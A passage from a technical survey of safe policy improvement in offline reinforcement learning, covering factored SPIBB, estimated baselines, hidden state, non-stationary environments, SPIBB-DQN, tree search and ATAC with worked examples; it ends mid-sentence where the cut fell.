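The two-way construction changes only how the proof counts errors. A user who knows something about the environment's structure can also get more evidence for each estimate from the same dataset. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) develops this idea from two 2019 papers by Simão and Spaan.

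He considers factored environments, where several variables describe the state and each depends directly on only a few others. In one example, a program controls the temperature of three rooms. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature doesn't depend directly on the third room's. To predict it, the algorithm can combine all records that match in the first two rooms' temperatures, even if the third room's differs. If SPIBB didn't use this structure, it would treat records that differ only in the third room's temperature as records of different states.

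If $\epsilon$ is the permitted $\ell_1$ error in a transition, the required counts are

$$m_{\text{flat}} = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}, \qquad m_{\text{factored}} = \frac{2n^2}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{|Q|\,2^{d}}{\delta} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of variables, $d$ is the number of values a variable can take, and $|Q|$ is the number of small distributions to estimate. The factor $n^2$ appears because the variables' errors add up, so the error allowed for each variable is only $\epsilon/n$ out of a total of $\epsilon$.

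A factored model can require more records per distribution but less data in total. One of Simão's benchmarks, SysAdmin, has eight machines in a ring, each either working or broken, which gives 256 states, and there are nine actions. If each machine depends on itself and its two neighbours, there are 576 small distributions to estimate. At $\delta = 0.1$, each one needs about 3.4 times as many records as a state-action pair does without the structure. But a machine and its neighbours have only 8 joint settings, compared with 256 states, so each distribution receives 32 times as many records as a state-action pair if the data are spread evenly. The total data required therefore falls by a factor of about nine.

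This is consistent with Simão's finding that the factored version can need about a tenth of the data. On a taxi problem with 500 states, 20 trajectories were enough for the factored version to improve on the baseline, while ordinary SPIBB needed at least 50. With 50 trajectories, the baseline scored −25.9, SPIBB −24.4 and the factored version −5.9. A greedy algorithm that used the same structure scored 5.6 with 50 trajectories but fell below the baseline on smaller datasets.

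Structure also helps when the baseline is deterministic. SPIBB cannot choose an action that the baseline never took in a state, but the factored version can learn about that action from other states where the relevant variables had the same values. With a deterministic baseline on SysAdmin, only the algorithms that used the structure found an improvement.

A user who doesn't know the structure can try to learn it from the data, given a limit on how many variables can influence any one variable. On a stock-trading problem, the factored version found an optimal policy with about 50 trajectories when given the structure and 200 when it had to learn it, while ordinary SPIBB needed 10,000. On the taxi problem, which is less suited to this representation, learning the structure made the method slightly more conservative than ordinary SPIBB.

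Even here, Simão didn't use the theoretical thresholds in the experiments but searched for the smallest ones that kept the algorithms safe. On SysAdmin with eight machines, he chose 50 for ordinary SPIBB and 10 for factored SPIBB, although the formulas require a higher count for the factored version.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) reduces the dependence on the number of states in another way. Its algorithm changes the policy only in states where some action has at least $N_\wedge$ records and an estimated value no lower than the baseline's, and follows the baseline everywhere else. The paper reports bounds that depend on $N_\wedge$ and the data but not on the number of states and actions. Such a bound is plausible partly because a dataset of a million records can contain at most 1,000 state-action pairs with 1,000 records each, however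 many states the environment has.

### Samples from logged trajectories

The Weissman inequality assumes a fixed number of independent samples. That assumption would hold if an experimenter could put the environment in a chosen state, try an action 20 times and record the results. In logged trajectories, however, the number of samples is random and can depend on the results themselves.

Suppose an action returns to the same state when it succeeds and ends the episode when it fails, and the baseline always repeats it. Every trajectory that reaches this state contributes exactly one failure. If 100 trajectories reach it and the dataset contains 150 records of the action, 100 are failures and 50 are successes. These two counts determine the estimated success rate, so one cannot treat the records as 150 independent samples.

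Consecutive records in a real trajectory are linked, because the next state in one record is the starting state of the following one. Wienhöft and colleagues define their dataset as trajectories generated by the baseline, but apply the inequality directly to the observed counts. Sharma and colleagues avoid this dependence by assuming that state-action pairs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

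A more careful proof can handle this by treating the data as if a long list of outcomes for each state-action pair were drawn in advance and the next one were used each time the pair occurred. The Markov property makes the outcomes on each list independent. The number of outcomes used still depends on their values, so the bound has to hold for every possible count at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide $\delta$ by the total number of records, which adds the logarithm of that number to $L$.

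This correction is proportionally much larger for the two-way formula than for the original SPIBB formula. For 100 states, the original formula's requirement rises from 100 million to about 130 million records per pair, and the two-way formula's rises from 21 million to about 50 million. The original formula therefore requires about 2.6 times as many records as the two-way formula, down from 4.8 times before the correction, although sharper arguments can make the correction smaller.

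The remedy mentioned for Adv-Soft-SPIBB, using only each trajectory's first visit to a state-action pair, also works here if the trajectories are independent, because whether a trajectory reaches a pair depends on what happened earlier, not on the outcome that follows. But if the dataset is one long trajectory, this leaves only one record per pair. The Wet Chicken task has no natural end, so this problem also affects the test by Scholl and colleagues, whose theorem assumes independent returns.

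### The threshold as a tuning parameter

Users of SPIBB can reply that they never intended to calculate the threshold from the theorem. They use the theorem to show that the error shrinks as the threshold rises, and experiments to find which values work. This defence has some support, because the worst-case bounds are clearly loose and thresholds of 10 or 20 kept SPIBB close to or above the baseline in many simulated runs. Many useful algorithms also have parameters that people choose by experiment.

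But a threshold chosen this way no longer comes with a meaningful $\zeta$ and $\delta$. At a threshold of 20 on the 25-state grid, the theorem guarantees with 90% confidence that the new policy loses no more than 126 minus the estimated gain, a bound that every policy certainly meets. The evidence of safety then comes from the simulations, and applies to a new problem only if that problem resembles the simulated ones.

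The guarantee that remains is mostly qualitative. SPIBB still copies the baseline for actions with few records, and the possible loss approaches zero if the threshold rises with the amount of data. Neither fact lets a user estimate how likely a particular policy is to be worse than the baseline.

To get a numerical guarantee, the user can hold out some trajectories and use them to apply the importance-sampling test of Thomas and colleagues to the finished policy. The test is valid for any threshold chosen without using those trajectories.

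## When the baseline is unknown, the state is hidden or the environment changes

More data shrink the errors that the error function measures, but they do not fix wrong assumptions about where the data came from. SPIBB's theorem assumes that a known baseline policy collected the dataset, that the recorded state contains everything relevant, and that the environment stays the same. Hospital records can violate all three assumptions because nobody wrote down the doctors' decision rule, the doctors noticed things missing from the file, and patients and treatments change over the years.

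### Estimating the baseline from the data

If the baseline's action probabilities are unknown, the obvious substitute is the frequency of each action in the data. Simão and colleagues use

$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} ,$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of recorded visits to state $s$. In states that the dataset never visits, they give every action the same probability. They then run SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB as if $\hat\pi_b$ were the baseline.

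Their theorem starts from any algorithm that, given the true baseline, achieves a tolerated loss $\zeta$ with failure probability $\delta$. With the estimated baseline, the failure probability rises to $\delta + 2\delta'$ and the tolerated loss to

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories and the user chooses $\delta'$. The extra term covers the possibility that the estimated baseline is worse than the true one. Changing the count threshold does not affect it. If a setting of the algorithm could remove this term, a user could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had generated it, and obtain a guarantee of nearly optimal performance.

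The proof splits the new policy's possible loss into two parts. The original theorem is supposed to limit how far the new policy falls below the estimated baseline, and the extra term limits how far the estimated baseline falls below the true one. To derive this term, Simão and colleagues compare how often the two baseline policies visit each state-action pair, since a policy's performance is the sum of the rewards weighted by its discounted visits. They bound the difference using the number of trajectories instead of the number of records, because the later steps of a trajectory depend on the earlier ones. A few very long trajectories may therefore provide little information about the baseline.

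Both parts of the proof rely on informal arguments. The original theorem applies to a baseline fixed before anyone sees the data, whereas $\hat\pi_b$ depends on the data. Simão and colleagues argue that $\hat\pi_b$ was more likely to generate this dataset than the true baseline was. But the theorem's failure probability is defined over datasets that the baseline generates, and $\hat\pi_b$ did not generate this one, however well it fits. They also bound the visits of $\hat\pi_b$ as if it were independent of the dataset, arguing that the dependence can only bring the policy and the dataset closer together, which is plausible but which they do not prove.

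The extra term is also very loose. In the three-action example, using the observed frequencies from 100 visits typically changes the baseline's success rate by about 0.005. The extra term is 0.69 at $\delta' = 0.025$, although no policy can lose more than 0.134. On the 25-state grid from the SPIBB experiments, the term is 5.0 with 10,000 trajectories and falls to 0.4, the largest possible loss, only at about 1.6 million. SPIBB's own error term falls to 0.4 only with about two million records for every state-action pair SPIBB changes. Not knowing the baseline therefore adds fairly little to a data requirement that was already impractically large.

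### Experiments with an estimated baseline

Simão and colleagues first tested the method on the random 50-state environments, with a good baseline ($\eta = 0.9$) and 250,000 runs per setting. They measured safety by the 1st percentile of performance, which 99% of runs exceed. This is a milder test than the mean over the worst 1% of runs.

With few trajectories, the estimated baseline performed slightly worse than the true one on average and much worse at the 1st percentile. SPIBB with the estimated baseline also did poorly at the 1st percentile on small datasets, where it was close to the estimated baseline itself, but it caught up with SPIBB using the true baseline at around 100 trajectories.

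On average, however, both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did slightly better with an estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that random errors make the estimated baseline better than the true one in some states and worse in others, and that the algorithm can avoid the bad ones. Simão also reports results for a poor baseline ($\eta = 0.1$), where all the algorithms improved reliably.

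The second test was the simulated helicopter, whose position and velocity are continuous, so exact counts are useless. Simão and colleagues imitated the baseline either with counts weighted by the similarity between states or with a neural network trained to predict the baseline's actions. The true baseline's mean return was 2.27. The table shows how often the new policy beat that mean over 1,000 datasets, and the new policy's mean return.

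| Baseline supplied | Algorithm | 3,000 transitions: better | Mean | 10,000 transitions: better | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | SPIBB | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| True | Soft-SPIBB | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Neural network | SPIBB | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Neural network | Soft-SPIBB | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Similarity counts | SPIBB | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 |
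| Similarity counts | Soft-SPIBB | 78.5% | 2.66 | 98.0% | 3.45 |
| None | Reward-adjusted | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| None | Deep Q-learning | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

The imitations performed poorly. With 10,000 transitions, the policy based on similarity counts had a mean return of 1.26, yet Soft-SPIBB reached 3.45 when it started from that policy. Simão and colleagues conclude that estimating the baseline loses little performance compared with knowing it, which is fair for the larger datasets.

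With 3,000 transitions, though, the share of SPIBB policies that failed to beat the baseline rose from 7% to between 42% and 49%. A user who chose SPIBB for its safety would care more about this than about the means. The only methods compared that needed no baseline did far worse still.

### Data from several policies, or from a different one

The theorem also assumes that a single policy generated all the trajectories. If several doctors with different habits treated the patients, $\hat\pi_b$ averages their habits, weighted by how often each doctor encountered each state. If the recorded state contains everything that matters, this averaged policy performs roughly as well as the doctors did on average. The new policy then has to match that average, so it may still be worse than the best doctor.

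SPIBB's theorem does not cover the case where the baseline is known but another policy collected the data. Laroche and colleagues tested this case by repeating their experiment on the 25-state grid with data from a uniformly random policy, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline.

In the worst 1% of runs, both versions of SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods when the threshold was 20. They were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 trajectories or fewer, which is a wider range of failures than with data from the baseline.

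Random data made the problem easier for Basic RL, which became safe with 100 trajectories. A random policy tries all actions equally often, so fewer state-action pairs have only one or two records, which can mislead the learner. The reward-adjusted method no longer outperformed Basic RL, and improving on the baseline was harder with high-confidence policy improvement.

Laroche and colleagues think the practical purpose of the assumption is to ensure that the data contain the routes the baseline prefers. A random policy eventually covers a grid of 25 states. In a larger environment, it might rarely reach the states where the baseline spends most of its time, so this experiment probably understates the risk.

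Sometimes the baseline is undefined in part of the state space. Simão describes a case study by Kosiorek (2020), who applied SPIBB to a simulated steel plant where a hand-written rule decided when to launch each ladle of scrap metal. SPIBB steadily improved on the rule, with better yield and less idle time. But the rule covered only the states it normally led to, so a small change in the policy could bring the plant to a state with no specified action. Simão and colleagues assign uniform probabilities to actions in unvisited states, which would let the algorithm run, but nothing suggests that acting at random there is safe.

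The rule also depended on the time since the last launch. SPIBB could copy the rule only if the recorded state included that time, which made the state space much larger.

### Why counts mislead when part of the state is hidden

Leaving out such a variable can make the estimates wrong however much data there is. Suppose a machine alternates between two internal states that look the same on its display. The correct action is "left" in one state and "right" in the other. An operator who tracks the alternation chooses correctly 90% of the time.

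In the log, each action succeeds in 90% of its records. A learner that sees only the display would estimate that always choosing "left" succeeds 90% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. The estimate is too high because most records of "left" come from moments when the operator knew that "left" was correct. More records would leave the estimate at 90%, and SPIBB's constraint would not apply because both actions are common in the log.

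Estimating the baseline does not help either. The log contains each action equally often, so $\hat\pi_b$ chooses at random and succeeds half of the time, whereas the operator succeeds 90% of the time. The extra term in the theorem shrinks towards zero as the number of trajectories grows, but the real loss stays at 0.4 per step. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the baseline's choices depend only on the recorded state. Doctors, for example, violate this assumption if they respond to how ill a patient looks and the record contains only laboratory results.

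### Using the baseline's memory as part of the state

The standard model for such problems is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision maker receives observations that depend on a hidden state. Treating the whole history of observations and actions as the state makes the process fully observable. But there are infinitely many possible histories, and most long ones occur only once in a dataset, so counting them is useless.

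In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) assume that a limited memory is enough, meaning that every history longer than some length $k$ is equivalent to one of length at most $k$. Two histories are equivalent if every action has the same expected reward after both and leads to equivalent histories with the same probabilities. Under this assumption, the infinite process reduces to a finite one whose states are the groups of equivalent histories.

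They also require the baseline to be a finite-state controller, which is a policy with a finite set of memory nodes. It chooses each action from the current node and observation, and has a rule for updating the node. The operator's policy is a controller with two nodes that alternate at every step, and a fixed maintenance schedule is another example.

The method works as follows:

1. Record the controller's memory node at each step along with the observation, action and reward.
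2. Treat each pair of a node and an observation as a state, and compute the estimated model from the counts as usual.
3. Run SPIBB on this model. The new policy keeps the old controller's memory nodes and update rule and changes only its choice of actions.

In the log from the operator example, "left" now always succeeds at one node and always fails at the other. With enough records of both actions, SPIBB chooses correctly every time and raises the success rate from 90% to 100%.

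As in SPIBB, the guarantee is that the new controller loses at most $\zeta$ compared with the old one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the memory assumption holds. Simão and colleagues also derive a smaller tolerated loss than applying SPIBB's theorem directly would give, because the controller's update rule is known and the next observation therefore determines the next memory node.

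Suppose there are four possible observations and four actions, and the controller remembers the last two observations. It needs $(4+1)^2 = 25$ nodes, where the extra 1 allows for an empty slot at the start. This gives 100 node-observation pairs, but each action can lead to at most four of them. Using 4 instead of 100 in the exponent of SPIBB's formula reduces the required count by a factor of about 6.7 at $\delta = 0.1$. Remembering a third observation would make the assumption more plausible, but it would also increase the number of pairs to 500 and spread the same data over five times as many states.

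Simão and colleagues tested the method with different amounts of memory on three standard benchmark problems. They report that it improved on the baseline more reliably than ordinary offline reinforcement learning, including on problems where no finite memory is enough for an optimal policy. No theorem covers those problems, so the results on them are evidence only about the benchmarks.

### When the controller remembers too little

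A violation of the memory assumption can be much more harmful than it was on those benchmarks. Consider a task with two steps. In the first, a careful action leaves a machine intact, while a hasty one earns 0.2 immediately but causes invisible damage. In the second step there is only one action, which earns 1 if the machine is intact and 0 if it is damaged. The baseline takes the careful action 90% of the time, so its expected return without discounting is

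$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92 .$$

If the controller does not remember the first action, the estimated model gives the second step an average value of 0.9 after either action. The hasty action then appears to be worth $0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$, compared with 0.9 for the careful one. With enough records of both, SPIBB always chooses the hasty action and earns 0.2. More data would not correct this error, since it would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

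Remembering one action is enough to solve this task. But the new policy has to use the baseline's memory, so the baseline's own controller has to distinguish all the histories that matter.

The importance-sampling test would detect this mistake, because every trajectory that begins with the hasty action has a return of 0.2. But in the operator example, the test would fail if the log omitted the memory node, because a user would then calculate the weights from the wrong probabilities.

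### Forecasting performance in a changing environment

Even a complete record may describe an environment that has since changed. In the three-action example, suppose that B's success rate fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 while the data were being collected. Its average was 0.6, compared with 0.534 for the baseline, so a method that pools all the records would eventually switch to B. But by the end of the period, always choosing B has a success rate of only 0.4. The baseline's rate has also fallen, because it chooses B on 37% of visits, but only to 0.46.

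Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, describe a changing environment as a sequence of decision processes $M_1, M_2, \dots$, one for each episode. The states and actions stay the same, but the transition probabilities and rewards can change between episodes. After $k$ episodes, they want a policy that is safe $m$ episodes later:

$$\Pr\big[\rho_{k+m}(\pi) \ge \rho_{k+m}(\pi_b)\big] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

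where $\rho_i(\pi)$ is the policy's expected performance in episode $i$. This is impossible if the environment can change arbitrarily, since past episodes would then contain no information about future ones.

One could assume that the model changes slowly. If the transition probabilities change by at most $\epsilon_P$ in $\ell_1$ distance from one episode to the next, and the expected rewards by at most $\epsilon_R$, then any policy's performance changes over $m$ episodes by at most

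$$m \left( \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P + \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} \right) .$$

These are the same horizon factors as in the bound on value error. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.001$, the performance could change by $0.38\,R_{\max}$ per episode, and after about 105 episodes the bound would allow any change at all. Chandak and colleagues therefore make an assumption about performance directly. They assume that every policy's performance follows a smooth trend over time,

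$$\rho(\pi, M_i) = \phi(i)\, w + \xi_i ,$$

where $\phi(i)$ is a fixed list of functions of the episode number, such as sine and cosine waves, $w$ is an unknown vector of weights that may differ between policies, and $\xi_i$ is independent noise with mean zero. If $\phi$ contains only a constant, this is the usual assumption that the environment doesn't change.

To forecast a candidate's performance, they use importance sampling to estimate what it would have earned in each past episode. They weight each reward using only the actions up to that point, which reduces the variance. They then fit the trend to these estimates by least squares and extend it to episode $k+m$. In the three-action example, a straight line fitted to B's estimates would predict about 0.4 for the next episode instead of 0.6.

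Estimating a trend takes more data than estimating an average. If the noise is equal in all episodes, the standard error of a fitted straight line at the end of the record is twice that of the average, so the same precision takes four times as many episodes. If the line is extended past the end by half the record's length, the standard error is 3.6 times that of the average. More complicated trends usually make the forecast even less certain.

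The rest of the method largely follows high-confidence policy improvement, but the baseline's future performance is also unknown, so the algorithm must forecast it separately. It accepts a candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's performance is above the upper bound on the baseline's, and it allots half of the failure probability to each bound. Like the ordinary robust test, this test is conservative because changes that affect both policies equally do not cancel out.

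Chandak and colleagues calculate the bounds with the wild bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by randomly changing the signs of the deviations from the fitted trend. This method allows the amount of noise to differ between episodes, as it can do greatly with importance-weighted returns. The resulting guarantee is only approximate for a finite dataset, as with the "semi-safe" tests of Thomas and colleagues.

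### When the trend breaks

The guarantee does not hold if the chosen functions cannot describe the trend. Chandak and colleagues give sudden changes as the clearest case, such as a robot being damaged or getting new sensors. They suggest checking the assumption with standard tests of how well the trend fits. These tests can reveal a jump in the past data, but they cannot rule out one between the last recorded episode and the deployment of the new policy. The chosen functions also stay the same as more data arrive, so the trend needs a lasting pattern, such as a regular cycle.

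Another assumption is that the policy's actions do not cause the changes. Suppose that users of a news website tire of sensational headlines when they see them often, and that the baseline rarely shows them. In the data, these headlines attract many clicks and show no downward trend. A new policy that shows them all the time would wear out the users' interest, and its performance would fall in a way that could not be predicted from past episodes. The change in the environment here is a hidden state, the users' fatigue, which carries over from one episode to the next. The forecast does not account for the policy's influence on later episodes.

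## Large state spaces and neural networks

Count-based methods also need states to recur in the data. In the simulated helicopter task from the earlier comparisons, the state consists of two positions and two velocities, and random noise disturbs all four at every step, so no state occurs twice. Every count is 0 or 1, so SPIBB puts every state-action pair in the bootstrapped set and returns the baseline.

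Rounding the states helps only a little. Dividing each of the four variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells, which with nine actions makes 90,000 state-action pairs. A dataset of 10,000 transitions then has an average of one record for every nine pairs, and each additional variable multiplies the number of pairs by ten. Coarser cells would contain more records each, but they would also combine records from states with different transitions or rewards.

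A neural network can estimate values in states it has never seen by generalising from similar ones, so exact visit counts no longer show how reliable its estimates are. One approach keeps SPIBB's rule but replaces either the counts or the algorithm that computes the policy. Another, called relative pessimism, drops the counts and chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline, as the robust regret objective does.

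### SPIBB-DQN

Laroche and colleagues first rewrite SPIBB so that it doesn't need an estimated model. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the action values $Q(s,a)$. For each record of an action $a$ in state $s$ with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, ordinary training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. SPIBB-DQN replaces the maximum with the value of the best choice that SPIBB's rule allows:

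$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} \pi_b(a'|s')\, Q(s',a') + \gamma \Big( \sum_{a' :\, (s',a') \notin \mathcal{B}} \pi_b(a'|s') \Big) \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \notin \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a') .$$

The first sum weights the estimated values of the bootstrapped actions by the baseline's probabilities. The last term gives all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions. If the next state were the one in the three-action example, with a threshold of 10, the ordinary target would use C's estimate of 0.67, while the SPIBB target would use $0.03 \times 0.67 + 0.97 \times 0.59$, or about 0.60. With a threshold of 0 the method is ordinary DQN, and with an infinite threshold it reproduces the baseline.

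Theorem 3 in the paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions, the only values that match these targets are those of the policy that model-based SPIBB computes. An algorithm that finds those values therefore has SPIBB's guarantee. The theorem does not cover neural networks, which may fit the targets badly, or the approximate counts that the method needs when states never repeat.

Laroche and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count that adds up the similarity of all records with the same action:

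$$\tilde N(s,a) = \sum_{i :\, a_i = a} \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(s, s_i)\big) ,$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two states. Records at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 contribute 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which gives a pseudo-count of 1.3.

Unlike a true count, a pseudo-count doesn't bound an error. A hundred records at a distance of 0.9 give a pseudo-count of 10, although none of them is close on a map whose sides have length 1. Nearby states can also behave very differently. The helicopter's motor melts if a velocity goes above 1, and each step of full thrust adds 0.1 to the velocity, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Full thrust therefore destroys the motor 16% of the time at a velocity of 0.85 and 84% of the time at 0.95. If the two states are otherwise identical, the formula gives them a similarity of 0.9. With a threshold of 10, twelve records of full thrust at 0.85 are then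 enough to remove full thrust at 0.95 from the bootstrapped set.

### Results on the helicopter task

The helicopter starts near one corner of a square with a random velocity and should land close to the opposite corner. Each of the nine actions applies backward, zero or forward thrust along each of the two dimensions. The only reward comes at the end. It is −1 if the motor melts, and otherwise it depends on the helicopter's distance from the target when it leaves the square. This reward reaches 10 very close to the target, is positive within 0.25 and is −1 beyond a distance of 1/3. The baseline is the policy of a DQN that trained online and stopped before it fully converged, with some randomness added to its choices.

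Laroche and colleagues tested datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions, with 300 runs for each size and threshold, as in the later Soft-SPIBB comparison. They report the mean and the 10%-CVaR, which here is the average over the worst 30 runs.

Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline. With 10,000 transitions, its mean was −0.5 and its 10%-CVaR was the lowest possible value. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline at every threshold of 1 or more, and a higher 10%-CVaR at thresholds of 8 or more. In preliminary runs on a single dataset, ordinary DQN produced very different policies depending on the random seed, while SPIBB-DQN was stable at thresholds of 4 or more. Some of DQN's risk therefore comes from the training procedure, and SPIBB's constraint reduces that risk too.

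In the comparison over the worst runs, the baseline's 10%-CVaR was below its mean because Laroche and colleagues evaluated each policy for only 10,000 steps. The baseline is one fixed policy, so the two figures would be equal if measured exactly. Beating the lower figure therefore doesn't show that every new policy matched the baseline's true performance.

They also varied the noise in the environment while keeping the baseline the same. Without noise, the baseline performed better, which left SPIBB-DQN less room to improve on it. With more noise, the target was hard for any policy to hit, but SPIBB-DQN still safely improved on the baseline.

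The method needs a distance that is meaningful for the task, which is why Laroche and colleagues chose the helicopter. For camera images, pixel differences are a poor guide to whether the same action will have the same effect. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) replaced the pseudo-counts with other uncertainty estimates, but any such estimate would need its own proof that it bounds the network's error. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that methods such as SPIBB have guarantees in tabular problems but lose them when extended heuristically to function approximation.

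### Tree search in the states the agent visits

Even when exact counts are available, computing the policy can be too slow. SPIBB's policy iteration evaluates every state in every round. A network of 30 machines, each working or broken, has about a billion states, most of which the agent will never visit.

*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) introduces MCTS-SPIBB, an algorithm that plans only for the current state. It simulates many possible futures from that state under SPIBB's rule, with more simulations on the branches that look promising. It then takes an action and searches again from the next state. Castellini and colleagues prove that the algorithm's policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. On three standard benchmarks, it scaled to significantly larger problems than SPIBB.

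This extension of SPIBB stays closer to the original theorem than the others in this section, but the theorem applies to the policy that the search converges to. An agent with a limited number of simulations per decision follows an approximation of that policy, and the convergence result alone doesn't bound how much worse the approximation performs.

Tree search reduces the computation but not the data requirement. With a billion states and a million records, almost every count is zero, so the agent mostly copies the baseline. For a tolerated loss of 0.1 in the settings of the data-requirement table, SPIBB's formula would require about $10^{15}$ records per changed pair. Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, extend the search to several agents and make use of a transition model and value function that split into smaller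 parts. Such structure can also help with the shortage of data, as the factored version of SPIBB showed. The journal version of the tree-search paper, *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, adds a variant of SPIBB that uses a more scalable form of dynamic programming.

### Relative pessimism

Cheng and colleagues do without counts altogether. Their method, Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), sets up a game between a policy $\pi$, called the actor, and a value function $f$, called the critic. The baseline $\pi_b$ must be the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. For any critic, the actor's apparent lead over the behaviour policy is

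$$L(\pi, f) = \text{average over the data of } \big[ f(s,\pi) - f(s,a) \big] ,$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the value of the recorded action and $f(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ would take in the same state. The critic has to be roughly consistent with the data. Its Bellman error $E(\pi, f)$ is the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the value it should have, which is the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state under $\pi$. The game is then

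$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} L(\pi, f^\pi), \qquad f^\pi = \arg\min_{f} \big[ L(\pi, f) + \beta\, E(\pi, f) \big] .$$

For each policy, the critic is the value function that makes the policy's lead as small as possible without fitting the data too badly. The larger the weight $\beta$, the more closely the critic must fit the data. A small $\beta$ makes the method very pessimistic because the critic can depart far from the data.

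A policy that copies the behaviour policy scores exactly zero. It takes the same actions with the same probabilities in each state, so $f(s,\pi)$ and $f(s,a)$ have the same average whichever $f$ the critic chooses. The policy that wins the game has the highest score, so it scores at least zero.

It remains to show that the score never exaggerates the true lead. Let $Q^\pi$ be the true value function of $\pi$. A standard identity states that $L(\pi, Q^\pi)$, averaged over unlimited data, equals $1-\gamma$ times the true difference in performance. Since $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, and $f^\pi$ minimises the sum of the two terms,

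$$(1-\gamma)\big[\rho(\pi, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*)\big] = L(\pi, Q^\pi) + \beta\, E(\pi, Q^\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi, f^\pi) + \beta\, E(\pi, f^\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi, f^\pi) .$$

The right-hand side is at least zero for the winning policy, so that policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues call this robust policy improvement because it holds for every $\beta \ge 0$.

In ordinary pessimism, also called absolute pessimism, the critic minimises the policy's estimated return instead of its estimated lead over the policy that collected the data. At $\beta = 0$, the critic can then give every action in every state the lowest possible value, so all policies have the same estimated return. Absolute pessimism guarantees an improvement only if the user sets $\beta$ well, and the right setting is hard to find from a fixed dataset.

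### The game in the three-action example

With a single decision, the critic's best reply has a simple form, and the actor's score becomes

$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a) - \pi_b(a)\big)\, \hat r(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\beta} \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a) - \pi_b(a)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a)} ,$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the estimated success rate. The first sum is the estimated gain. The second is a penalty for moving away from the baseline, and a given change to C costs 20 times as much as the same change to A, because the baseline takes C a twentieth as often. Solving the game on the 100 recorded visits gives these policies:

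| Weight $\beta$ | A | B | C | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.534 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.550 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.575 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.545 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |

The new policy beats the baseline for every positive $\beta$ up to about 127, a wide range for such a small dataset. Above that, the critic has to fit the data so closely that it reproduces C's estimate, which is high by chance, and the policy makes the same mistake as the greedy learner. The proof for all $\beta$ assumed unlimited data, and here there are only 100 visits.

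The penalty depends on how often the baseline takes an action, not on the number of records. If the dataset grew tenfold with the same success rates, the policies in the table would not change. The method makes use of the extra data only if the user raises $\beta$ as the dataset grows.

### What the function classes have to contain

ATAC searches for the critic in a function class $\mathcal{F}$ and for the actor in a policy class $\Pi$, such as all networks of a certain size. The safety proof requires realizability, which means that for every policy in $\Pi$, $\mathcal{F}$ contains the policy's true value function, or at least a function with almost no Bellman error on the states and actions that policies in $\Pi$ reach. The proof also requires $\Pi$ to contain the behaviour policy.

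If realizability fails, the critic may be unable to represent the low values that should keep the actor from choosing poorly sampled actions. Suppose every function in $\mathcal{F}$ gives B and C the same value. Together they succeeded in 24 of 40 tries, a rate of 0.6, but 37 of those tries were of B and contain no information about C. At $\beta = 25$, always taking C now gets the same positive score as always taking B, although it succeeds 0.134 less often than the baseline. More data would not correct this, because the pooled rate would settle at 0.585, still above A's 0.5.

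A third assumption, completeness, requires that for any $f$ in the class, the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state is also close to a function in the class, at least on the data. ATAC needs completeness for a second theorem, though not for safety. This theorem shows that with a well-chosen $\beta$ the method can compete with any policy whose states and actions the data cover well.

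### The statistical error

For a finite dataset, Proposition 6 of the paper adds an error term. If $n$ is the total number of records and $\bar\pi$ is the policy the algorithm returns, then with high probability

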